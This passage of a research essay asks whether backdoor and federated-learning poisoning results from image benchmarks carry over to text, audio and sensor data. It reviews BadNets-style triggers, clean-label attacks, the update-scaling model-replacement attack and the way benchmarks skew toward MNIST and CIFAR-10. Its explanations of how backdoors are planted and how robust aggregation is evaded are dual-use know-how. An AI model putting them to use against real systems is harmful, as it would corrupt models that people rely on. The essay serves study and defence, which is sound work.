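# Do backdoor and federated-learning attack results on image benchmarks carry over to text, audio and sensor data?

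## Backdoor attacks, federated learning and what it means for a result to carry over

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally except when a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives an answer that the attacker picked in advance. A trigger can be a patch of pixels on a photograph, a word in a sentence, a tone in a recording or a shift in a few sensor values. Images, text, audio and sensor readings are different kinds of input data, or modalities. Most backdoor research has used images, so anyone who runs a speech assistant or a fall detector has to ask how much of it applies to their system.

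### The patch attack on images

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the backdoor attack its standard form in *BadNets*. They started with a network that read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels into the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copies' labels, so that a stamped 1 might be labelled 5. They then added the copies to the training set, retrained the network, and tested it on held-out images with and without the stamp.

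The single-pixel version was tested on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who checks the model on ordinary test images would see nothing wrong. The error on stamped digits, meaning the share that did not get the attacker's label, never exceeded 0.09%.

The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a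 real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Some of the set-up favoured the attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, as a cloud provider might, and in some of the digit runs they changed the step size and batch size to get the training to converge. An attacker who can only add files to a public dataset can't change those settings. Gu and colleagues also put the trigger in the bottom right corner because that corner is always dark in MNIST, so no unmodified digit could set off the backdoor.

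### Labels, poisoning rates and scores

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the digit experiments, a higher rate made the backdoor more reliable but the model less accurate on clean digits. A rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that it changes the labels of the altered examples. Those false labels can give it away, because a person can easily spot a frog labelled "bird". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, a rate of 0.2%. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and inspected by hand the training images whose labels fitted its predictions worst. Among the worst 300 or so, they found about 20 of the poisoned images.

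A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats dirty-label and clean-label attacks as the two families that dominate the image literature, and *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) draws the same line for systems that interpret speech. The obvious way to build a clean-label attack is to stamp only images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this and it mostly failed: even at 25% poisoning, only one class got above 50% attack success. (The 25% presumably counts images of the target class, which makes up only a tenth of the dataset. Papers do not all use the same denominator.)

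Their explanation is that the network can already recognise a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, so it has little need to learn the patch. They got around this by making the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the patch. One method uses a generative model to blend the image towards another class, and the other adds a small perturbation that raises a separate network's error. Clean-label attacks still tend to need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found the explanation reasonable but noted that only one experiment, on CIFAR-10, supported it.

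CIFAR-10 is used throughout this field. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, spread evenly over ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive them at around 224 by 224 pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.02% of an ImageNet image at that size, so even moving an attack from one image dataset to another requires deciding what counts as the same trigger.

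Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR), in the form that Turner and colleagues give, is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right]$$

where x is a test input with true label y, T adds the trigger, and f is the attacked model. The other number is the drop in clean accuracy, which compares an honest model with the attacked one on inputs without the trigger:

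$$\text{drop} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f_{\text{honest}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f_{\text{attacked}})$$

The condition after the bar in the ASR formula excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class. Koffas and colleagues instead define the rate over all poisoned inputs. If a study includes the target class, a perfect model with no backdoor scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on a balanced test of positive and negative film reviews. Comparing an image figure with a text figure therefore requires knowing whether each study included the target class.

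A trigger can also confuse a model that nobody has attacked. The trigger-only rate measures how often an unattacked model gives the target class once the trigger is added. Gu and colleagues did not report this rate, but they did find that the yellow square alone lowered their unattacked network's average accuracy on traffic signs from 90.0% to 82.0%. If a trigger lowers accuracy that much without a backdoor, some of a measured success rate may come from the disruption it causes rather than from the backdoor.

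### Planting a backdoor through federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data from many participants, called clients, without collecting the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones and tablets, where the training data might be somebody's photos or everything they type. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of them trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, which it uses to start the next round.

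The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, write as

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, w_t^{(k)}$$

Here S_t is the set of clients selected in round t, w_t^(k) is the model that client k has trained, and p_k is a weight proportional to the size of that client's dataset. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use equal weights instead in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, because a malicious client could misreport how much data it has. They found that published experiments use both versions, which makes results harder to compare.

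Client data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. For example, one person may photograph mostly dogs and another mostly food. This makes a defender's job harder because honest updates already differ considerably from each other.

A malicious client can stamp and relabel its own data exactly as in BadNets, but Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that this alone does little. In their CIFAR-10 set-up there were 100 clients, ten of them took part in each round, and each update moved the shared model by only a hundredth of the change the client had made. Averaging cancels most of the backdoor and later rounds erase the rest. So they enlarged the update. Their server computes

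$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - G_t)$$

where G is the shared model, the L_i are the models from the m selected clients, n is the total number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits

$$\tilde{L} = G_t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G_t)$$

The attacker multiplies its change by n/η, which cancels the server's scaling by η/n. Once the shared model has nearly converged, the honest clients' changes roughly cancel one another, leaving approximately X. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker multiplied its change by 100.

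One such update, from one client in one round, immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%. In a comparison test of ordinary data poisoning, with a pixel pattern and "bird" as the target, the backdoor's accuracy stayed at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset.

The backdoor's accuracy then fades as honest clients keep training the shared model on data that contain no backdoor. The speed of this depends on the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly used semantic triggers, which are natural parts of the content and need no editing of the picture: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. The striped wall backdoor lasted longer than the green car one. They guess that green cars look more like honest clients' data, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. Dao and colleagues measure durability by continuing training for 300 rounds after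 the attack stops. The attacker may also have to get past a robust aggregation rule, which the server uses to try to limit the effect of any malicious update.

### Four meanings of "it transfers"

Someone who says that an attack result from CIFAR-10 transfers to audio may mean only that the attack can be built for audio. This is the weakest claim and is often easy to meet. For example, Koffas and colleagues list triggers that researchers have used in different kinds of data, with a pixel pattern for images, a phrase for text, a tone for speech and a subgraph for graph data.

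They may mean that the success rate stays similar. This claim is stronger and harder to test, because it assumes a comparable trigger at a comparable poisoning rate, and there is no obvious way to compare a trigger of nine pixels with one that lasts a tenth of a second in audio.

People who say a result carries over may mean that the ranking stays the same, so whichever attack or defence beat its rivals on images also beats them on audio. Anyone who picks a defence from a published results table relies on this.

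Saying that a result carries over may also mean that the explanation still holds, so that the method works on the new data for the same reason. This can fail even between two image datasets. In networks trained on MNIST digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that specialised in recognising the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, where the neurons dedicated to the trigger were in the last convolutional layer. They suspect that the sticker's varying size and angle forced the network to build its detector over several layers. A defence that inspects first-layer filters would therefore have seemed well founded on MNIST but would have missed the backdoor in the traffic-sign networks.

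Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a similar difference between images and text. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's accuracy dipped after the attack and then recovered, which they attributed partly to the attacker's low learning rate. On a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, it did not dip. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of that model's weights, and clients update only the embeddings of words that occur in their own data. If the trigger sentence is rare, few clients update the weights that hold the backdoor.

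An attack can carry over from images to audio even when the ranking of defences against it does not. In an invented example, a team attacks an image classifier with a corner patch and a spoken-command classifier with a short beep, and both attacks succeed 95% of the time. The team then tests two defences: smoothing, which blurs the input slightly before classification, and pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. On images, smoothing cuts the attack's success rate to 10% and pruning cuts it to 40%. On recordings, pruning again cuts it to 40%, but smoothing only cuts it to 80%, so pruning is the better defence there.

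### What a single case can settle

How much testing a result needs depends on the claim being made. "An attacker can plant a backdoor in a federated model" is an existence claim, and one properly run experiment on CIFAR-10 or any other dataset supports it. The attack does not have to be reliable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count their attack as a success if it sometimes works and the backdoor is accurate for at least one round. They argue that a security hole is dangerous even if nobody can exploit it every time.

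The claim that a defence protects federated models is general, so one successful attack can refute it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, writes that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at test time to fool an honestly trained model. Other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences against these to be wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in another such defence and asked for a high degree of evidence for any new one. The same logic applies to backdoor defences, though their track record may differ.

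Carlini and colleagues insist, however, that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model, the conditions under which the defence is claimed to work. If a defence is claimed to stop pixel patches on small images, a successful backdoor triggered by a beep in audio does not refute it, but it does if the defence was presented as effective for federated learning in general. Even within images, a claim can be broader than the tests behind it. Herath and colleagues attacked several robust aggregation rules with triggers such as sunglasses on a face, and they warn against robustness claims that rest only on synthetic patches.

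Attack papers make general claims too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call federated learning "generically vulnerable", which experiments on two tasks alone cannot establish. They also argue that any client controls its own update, and that the server cannot inspect updates if it uses encryption to keep them private. This argument does not depend on whether the data are images or text, so it applies more widely than their measured success rates.

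## Which data the published attacks and defences were tested on

Two groups of researchers have counted which datasets this field uses, one for backdoor research in general and one for federated-learning defences. Both found that image datasets are used far more than other kinds, but both counts have errors or gaps that affect the size of the lead they report.

### Backdoor benchmarks and their datasets

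A backdoor benchmark is a shared collection of datasets, attacks and defences, with code that runs them under the same settings. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six earlier benchmarks with the one it introduces. It lists TrojAI, TrojanZoo and BackdoorBox as covering only images, OpenBackdoor as covering only text, and BackdoorBench and Backdoor101 as covering both. None of them covers audio. BackdoorBench needs separate code for images and text because they differ in data processing, model loading and training. BackdoorMBTI adds audio, and its developers used it to run image defences on text and audio, but it has no sensor data.

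The TrojAI entry was out of date. TrojAI is a US government programme that runs competitions in telling backdoored models from clean ones, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the models. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists image rounds from June 2020 and a text round, on sentiment classification, from March 2021, more than four years before Yu and colleagues' paper came out. According to NIST, the models in a later round's training data read English text and either judge its sentiment, pick out names or answer questions about it. The programme then moved on to PDF files, Android apps, network traffic, reinforcement learning and, in April 2024, large language models. No round up to then used audio. With TrojAI corrected, three of the six benchmarks cover both images and text, and some of the other entries may also be out of date.

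Yu and colleagues also list the backdoor papers that used each of BackdoorMBTI's 11 datasets in experiments. Counting their citations gives these totals:

| Dataset | Kind of data | Task | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images | Objects | 32 |
| GTSRB | Images | Traffic signs | 25 |
| TinyImageNet | Images | Objects | 17 |
| CelebA | Images | Faces | 3 |
| IMDb | Text | Sentiment of film reviews | 6 |
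| SST-2 | Text | Sentiment | 2 |
| AG's News | Text | News topics | 2 |
| DBpedia | Text | Topics | 1 |
| Speech Commands | Audio | Spoken commands | 3 |
| GTZAN | Audio | Music genres | 0 |
| VoxCeleb1 | Audio | Speaker identity | 0 |

Many papers appear in several rows. Counting each paper once, 43 of the 48 used at least one of the image datasets, seven used text and three used audio. Only the paper on STRIP used all three kinds of data. STRIP is a defence that heavily alters an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant.

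These 48 papers are not a random sample of backdoor research. Yu and colleagues picked the datasets first, partly because they were public and already popular with backdoor researchers, so a paper that used any other dataset had no way of getting into the table. (The zeros for GTZAN and VoxCeleb1 are hard to square with "popular".)

The table also seems to miss more work on text and audio than on images. The BackdoorMBTI toolkit includes four attacks that other researchers designed for text and three for audio. The table includes none of the seven papers behind those attacks, but it includes the papers behind four of the toolkit's eight image attacks. The three audio attacks must have been tried on some recordings, so the real gap between images and audio is probably smaller than 43 papers to 3, though it would take many missing audio papers to close it.

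### What a review asked for in 2020

In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) found that attacks had already spread beyond images to text, audio, wireless signals, chip-design software and game-playing agents, while most defences still focused on image classification.

Their review compares 27 defences and rates whether each can work outside the domain it was designed for. More than half were rated no. All five methods that search the training data for odd examples got at least a partial yes, but eight of the nine that inspect a finished model before anyone uses it got a no. Several of those eight try to reconstruct the trigger, which for images means finding a small pattern of pixels that makes the model assign every picture to the same class.

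Gao and colleagues based these ratings on reading the papers and did not run the defences on new data. They praise STRIP, which Gao helped develop, as generic, and it had at least been tested on text and audio. Some other defences had been tested narrowly even on images. NEO's designers, for example, had validated it only with square triggers.

The review recommends that authors "clearly clarify the generalization when devising a countermeasure". It makes the same criticism about tasks as about data. A defence for a classifier may not work on a model that produces a sequence of words or chooses actions, even if someone adapts it to the new kind of input.

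### Fifty defences for federated learning

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count for federated learning. It classifies 50 defence papers by dataset, attack, distribution of client data, training algorithm, scale and method of evaluation. The same group reviewed 50 defences in a 2023 workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*. The 2025 version adds more pitfalls, experiments on two more defences and a language dataset.

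The first pitfall they list is using "intrinsically robust" datasets. If a dataset is so easy that an attack barely hurts the model even without a defence, a good result is weak evidence that the defence works. MNIST is their main example. They write that around 30% of the 50 papers used MNIST alone, and they criticise relying only on image classification.

Neither statement matches the table in their appendix. According to the table, 35 of the 50 papers (70%) used MNIST, but only six (12%) used nothing else. About 20 used at least one non-image dataset. Most of those datasets are tables of numbers, such as purchase, loan or census records. Some are text, including Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, which appears three times. Two of the defences, FLTrust and FedRecover, were tested on HAR, a dataset of human activities recorded by phone sensors. No paper in the table used audio.

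So the field uses MNIST more widely than the 30% suggests, but it also uses more non-image data than Khan and colleagues say. A reader looking for a defence tested on tabular data has a decent chance of finding one, but the table contains no speech examples.

Most of the 50 papers in the table deal with untargeted poisoning, in which malicious clients try to lower the shared model's accuracy on all inputs. Khan and colleagues list a backdoor among the attacks for only about 16 papers, and only about six of those also used data other than images. The number that tested a backdoor on non-image data may be even lower, since a paper that used both a backdoor and a text dataset did not necessarily combine them.

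### How much the choice of dataset changes the result

Khan and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using untargeted poisoning rather than backdoors. In their main attack, malicious clients estimate the average honest update and send updates that push every weight in the opposite direction. Unless noted otherwise, 20% of the clients are malicious.

The first test of the attack was against trimmed mean, a robust aggregation rule. For each weight in the model, the server sorts the values it received, discards the highest and lowest ones and averages the rest. When the clients trained with FedAvg, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by at most about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, under the same rule, accuracy fell by as much as 50%. Researchers who tested trimmed mean only on MNIST with FedAvg could easily conclude that the problem was solved. The small loss on MNIST also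 depended on the training algorithm. With FedSGD, a slower method in which each client sends a single gradient per round, the same attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 12 points.

FLDetector did even worse when the data changed. This defence predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes the clients whose actual updates differ most from the prediction. On slightly noisy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), it detected every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, it missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honest updates being similar on the two easier datasets, which makes a malicious one stand out, but more varied on FEMNIST, where differences between writers make malicious updates harder to detect.

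The third defence, FedRecover, is meant to repair a model after an attack by estimating what the clients would have sent without the attack. It raised MNIST accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% originally. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models stayed 11 and 19 points below the original. These results aren't fully comparable, because the MNIST runs used FedSGD and the other two used FedAvg. But Khan and colleagues found elsewhere that FedAvg makes recovery easier, so this difference should have helped FedRecover on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10.

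All of these datasets contain only small images. There is little reason to expect a defence's MNIST results to hold for speech if it can catch every attacker on one set of handwritten characters and none on another.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 also don't come divided among clients, so federated-learning researchers have to invent a way to split up the images. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods on Fashion-MNIST, using trimmed-mean aggregation. One method sorts clients into groups whose members all have very similar data. The other gives each client its own mix of classes and its own amount of data, which is closer to the real datasets they examined. At the most uneven setting of each method, the model's accuracy under attack was 75% with the first and 59% with the second. Without an attack, the accuracies differed by only two percentage points.

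CIFAR-10's equal class sizes are also rare in practice. To test the effect of unequal sizes, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from every class except one. Under attack, the model classified 48% of the test images correctly, compared with about 43% when the classes were balanced. The one large class raised that overall figure, and the average accuracy per class was only 27%.

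Their only experiment on language used StackOverflow, a dataset of posts from 342,477 users, each treated as a client. The model was a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the server picked 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. The attack did serious damage with 20% malicious clients but had no effect with fewer than 2%, even though the server used plain averaging and no defence. Earlier researchers had measured some damage on two image datasets and a table of purchases with as few as 0.01% malicious clients.

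This result can't show that text models are harder to poison, because the experiment changed the number of clients, the network and the task along with the kind of data. If 2% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, an average round contains one attacker. Running the same attack on images with the same number of clients would have helped to separate these factors. The server only averaged the updates, so the experiment didn't test whether trimmed mean, FLDetector or FedRecover work on text. Khan and colleagues consider the last two unusable at this scale, because both need a regular history of updates from each client and a phone may take part in only a few rounds.

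### What federated learning is used for

Khan and colleagues name three deployed systems: Google's Gboard keyboard, which predicts the next word; Apple's Siri, which recognises speech; and a system at the Chinese bank WeBank that predicts credit risk. They take text, audio and tabular data as input, respectively, and none of them classifies images.

Credit risk is the best covered of the three, since two of the 50 defence papers used loan data and others used similar tabular data. The StackOverflow experiment covers next-word prediction, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. None of the 50 defence papers tested speech recognition. Khan and colleagues also mention an application to activity recognition, the task in the HAR dataset, and they list multimodal time series among the things they have not tested.

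Federated learning does have applications to images. McMahan and colleagues had people's photos in mind when they proposed it, and hospitals might use it to train on chest X-rays without sharing them. But chest X-rays are very different from the 32-by-32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

The deployed tasks also differ from the benchmarks in their outputs. A CIFAR-10 model picks one of ten labels, so an attack on it has an obvious target class and success rate. A speech recogniser produces a whole sentence, so anyone measuring a backdoor in it must first decide whether success means one changed word, a complete sentence of the attacker's choice, or something in between.

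*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same criticism of the literature. It adds that an image-only test usually covers only one family of networks, most often convolutional networks, while tables and text normally call for other designs. It cites Khan and colleagues for the claim that most studies use simple images, so that claim should not count as a second, independent finding. The paper's own framework covers images, text and tables, but not audio or sensor readings.

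They also looked at 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. Only three offered any robust aggregation rule, and the other 11 listed no protection against poisoning. An operator of one of those 11 would first need to know how well plain averaging resists poisoning on their own kind of data, which a table comparing defences on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure.

### Why researchers keep using images

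The most obvious reason to start with CIFAR-10 is that experiments on it take little compute. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the whole training set takes up about 150 megabytes. Khan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs used 100 clients and 100 rounds, while the StackOverflow runs used hundreds of thousands of clients and 1,500 rounds. With small runs, researchers can vary the trigger, the poisoning rate and the defence many times. BackdoorBench, for example, reports 8,000 trials on image datasets.

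Using the same benchmark also makes results easier to compare. If 32 earlier papers used CIFAR-10, the results of a new defence tested on it can be set beside theirs, at least where the other settings match. Each new paper on CIFAR-10 therefore gives other researchers another reason to use it. Much of the shared code is also written for images, and Yu and colleagues found TrojanZoo, one of the larger toolkits, difficult to extend to other data.

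Image triggers are also easier to show to a reader. Anyone can look at a printed stop sign with a yellow square on it and judge whether a driver would notice, but no one can judge a beep from a printed page. Yu and colleagues' list of attacks shows how much the field's vocabulary depends on being able to see the trigger. It labels each image and text attack as visible or invisible, but leaves that column blank for all four audio attacks.

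These arguments support using images first, but they are weaker for MNIST, which is familiar and takes little compute but can make a poor defence look good. The effort required also doesn't explain why there is so little work on audio, since Speech Commands is public and contains 105,829 recordings of 35 spoken commands, and Yu and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional network for speech recognition.

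## How images, text, sound and sensor readings differ as carriers of a trigger

Neural networks process images, text, sound and sensor readings as numbers, so a network that can learn to link a patch of pixels to a label can presumably also learn to link a word or a tone to a label. But the numbers are structured differently in each type of data, which affects what an attacker can add to an input and how much of the addition reaches the model.

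### Small changes and whole words

A CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. An attacker can raise one of them from 120 to 122 without anyone noticing. The attacker can also compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value affects the network's error. One version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack relied on such gradients.

Words can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can. A text model stores each word as its number in a vocabulary list, and consecutive numbers don't indicate related words. The model converts each number into an embedding, which is continuous and has a gradient, but a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker must use the nearest real word, whose embedding may be quite different, or try many substitutions. Attacks that compute a faint perturbation therefore need a new design for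 text, as do defences that use gradients to reconstruct a trigger.

An attacker can slightly alter sound and most sensor readings, as with images, by changing an amplitude or an acceleration a little. Discrete input, such as text, has a different advantage for the attacker, because a typed word can reach the model exactly as it did in training, while a sticker on a stop sign looks different in the rain.

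### Position

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a patch in one corner also responds to it in another. If the network averages these responses over all positions, little information about location remains. For this reason, Koffas and colleagues expected that moving the trigger would hardly matter in their image experiments.

Order matters more in text. For example, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. Inserting a word also shifts every later word by one position, whereas adding a patch to an image or a tone to a recording doesn't move the rest of the input.

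A convolution along the time axis of a time series can detect the same pattern at any moment, but not necessarily in every channel. Each filter has separate weights for each channel, so a jolt on an accelerometer's vertical axis is a different input from the same jolt on a horizontal axis.

Some of these differences come from the network rather than the data. Koffas and colleagues used convolutional networks for text as well as images, and many newer image models are transformers, which need explicit information about position. If position matters in a text experiment but not in an image experiment, the cause could be the data or the network.

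Semantic triggers vary more than fixed patterns. Feng and Stiller (*CACTUS*, 2026) attacked a form of federated learning in which clients exchange models directly instead of through a server. Their triggers were a cough mixed into a spoken command, a phrase about sources or evidence added to a headline, sunglasses painted onto a face, and shifts in five measurements of a small computer's behaviour. A cough can vary in timing and length, and a phrase has to fit its headline. Feng and Stiller argue that this variation changes the model's internal representation inconsistently, which makes the backdoor harder to plant.

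The attack isolates the change that the trigger causes and trains the model to give the target label when that change appears in other examples. For speech and device data, it subtracts the representation of the clean example from that of the triggered one. For text, it compares the triggered headline with a copy that has the added words masked. For images, it uses only the region around the eyes. The same general design worked for all four kinds of data, but the calculation that isolates the change had to be adapted.

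### Preprocessing

Most systems transform an input before the model receives it. In Koffas and colleagues' image experiments, this preprocessing only normalised the pixel values, which leaves a patch intact. Other kinds of data often go through more preprocessing.

The film-review experiments used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and fixed every review's length at 250 words. A system with such a vocabulary typically replaces all other words with one placeholder, so the model may be unable to distinguish a very rare trigger word from other rare words. If the software keeps only the first 250 words, a trigger at the end of a 400-word review is lost. Many newer models instead split rare words into common fragments, which preserves the trigger word but may turn it into three or four tokens.

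For sound, the sampling rate sets a limit. A recording with f_s samples per second can represent frequencies only up to the Nyquist limit:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{f_s}{2}$$

Koffas and colleagues used a 7 kHz tone as the trigger in recordings with 16,000 samples per second, which can hold frequencies only up to 8 kHz. If a telephone system converts such a recording to 8,000 samples per second, the limit drops to 4 kHz. A proper converter filters the tone out, while one that skips the filter turns it into a 1 kHz tone, in the middle of the range of speech. Either way, the recording no longer contains the tone used in training. A recording at 16,000 samples per second can't hold an ultrasonic trigger unless the microphone shifts it to a lower frequency.

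Speech systems also often replace the recording with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which Koffas and colleagues used as input. The software computes them in several steps:

1. It cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames.
2. It measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
3. It adds up the energy within bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly in line with human hearing.
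4. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy.
5. It applies a cosine transform and keeps the first few results, often 13, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum.

Converting audio to MFCCs can change a trigger considerably. On a common version of the mel frequency scale, the range from 0 to 1 kHz gets about seven times as much room as the range from 7 to 8 kHz, so tones at 7.0 and 7.2 kHz can come out almost the same. The logarithm makes a faint tone affect the result more in a quiet band than in a loud one. MFCCs also leave out phase, the point each sound wave has reached in its cycle, so a trigger hidden in the phase may vanish.

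The frames can even make a trigger's position matter. With 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, a one-second recording has 98 frames. A 20-millisecond tone in the middle overlaps four or five of them, but the same tone at the very start overlaps only two, unless the software pads the recording.

Sensor systems usually cut a continuous stream into windows. If each window has 128 readings and the windows don't overlap, a 20-reading trigger at a random moment falls across a boundary about 15% of the time. If the windows overlap by half, at least one window always contains the whole trigger, and a single altered moment can produce two poisoned training examples. Some systems then reduce each window to summary features. Feng and Stiller's device data, for example, have 31 for every 30 seconds of behaviour. If a feature is a 30-second average, a one-second spike raises it by only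 a thirtieth of the spike's height.

### Triggers that change the right answer

Adding a trigger word to a text can change its correct label, whereas a patch in the corner of a bird photograph leaves the correct label as "bird". For example, adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" turns a positive review into a negative one. If the attacker's target label is "negative", a model that labels the altered review negative is correct, so the test has not shown a backdoor.

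Some trigger words, such as "not", clearly change a text's meaning and are easy to avoid, but other triggers are harder to judge. Feng and Stiller's text model classifies headlines from a forum about the war in Ukraine as taking the Ukrainian point of view, the Russian one or neither. Their trigger adds a mention of a source or of evidence. They designed these additions to leave the correct label unchanged, but a source could plausibly affect whose view a headline seems to express.

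Their device data raise a similar problem. The model separates normal behaviour from eight kinds of malware, and the trigger moves five features towards their median values for normal behaviour. Even a model that nobody has attacked may be more likely to classify the altered malware as normal, so the trigger-only rate matters more here than for a corner patch.

### How much of the input carries the class

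A truck usually covers hundreds of pixels in a photograph, so a small patch leaves most of it visible. By contrast, the meaning of "I expected to hate this, but I didn't" depends heavily on the last word. The spoken words "tree" and "three" differ mainly in their first sound, which a short tone might cover.

A trigger that overwrites the evidence for the true class may cause a mistake even in a model with no backdoor. How widely the evidence is spread through the input may also affect clean-label attacks. Turner and colleagues argue that these attacks struggle on CIFAR-10 because the model can classify the poisoned images without relying on the trigger. If they are right, the same attack should work better when the evidence for the class is thin, as in a short, ambiguous sentence. But a reviewer may repeat the same verdict ten times in a long review, so the spread of evidence depends on the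 dataset as well as the modality.

### Sensor channels

Physical laws link the channels of many sensor systems. The three axes of an accelerometer in a phone at rest register a combined 9.8 metres per second squared because of gravity. If the phone tilts, the split between the axes changes and the gyroscope records a rotation. An attacker who adds 3 metres per second squared to the vertical axis of a phone on a table for five seconds produces a recording of a phone accelerating upwards to 15 metres per second. A model might learn this trigger easily, but a simple consistency check would catch it.

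An attacker can try to respect such links. Feng and Stiller took correlation into account when they chose which five features to alter, along with the cost of altering them and other criteria. (Their features describe how a Raspberry Pi computer behaves, so no law of physics ties them together as it does the axes of an accelerometer.)

Sensor readings also vary by device and wearer. One phone's accelerometer may read slightly high, and a watch on the left wrist records different movements from a phone in a pocket. A small constant shift that acts as a trigger on one device could be an ordinary calibration error on another. In federated learning, each client may have only one device and one wearer, so this variation appears as differences between clients.

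False labels are harder to notice in sensor data than in images or audio. A person can check 300 pictures by eye, as Turner and colleagues did, or listen to 300 one-second recordings in five minutes, but almost nobody can look at 128 readings from six channels and tell whether they show someone climbing stairs. This difficulty weakens one of the main reasons for using a clean-label attack on sensor data.

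### Why equal percentages are not equal strength

Researchers often describe a trigger's size as a share of the input. The smallest triggers that Koffas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 images, film reviews and spoken commands work out as follows:

| Trigger | Calculation | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patch on a 32×32 image | 16 ÷ 1,024 | 1.6% |
| One word in a 250-word review | 1 ÷ 250 | 0.4% |
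| 20 ms tone in a one-second recording | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% |

A trigger can cover 1.6% of an image, of a 250-word review (four words) or of a one-second recording (16 milliseconds). Matching this percentage doesn't make triggers equally noticeable, since a barely visible patch and a bright white one can both cover 1.6% of an image.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, use a measure that takes the data into account. They describe a trigger by its direction v, a vector of length 1 that gives the pattern of changes across the input, and by its size α. The trigger's strength in units of the data's own variation is

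$$\alpha T, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

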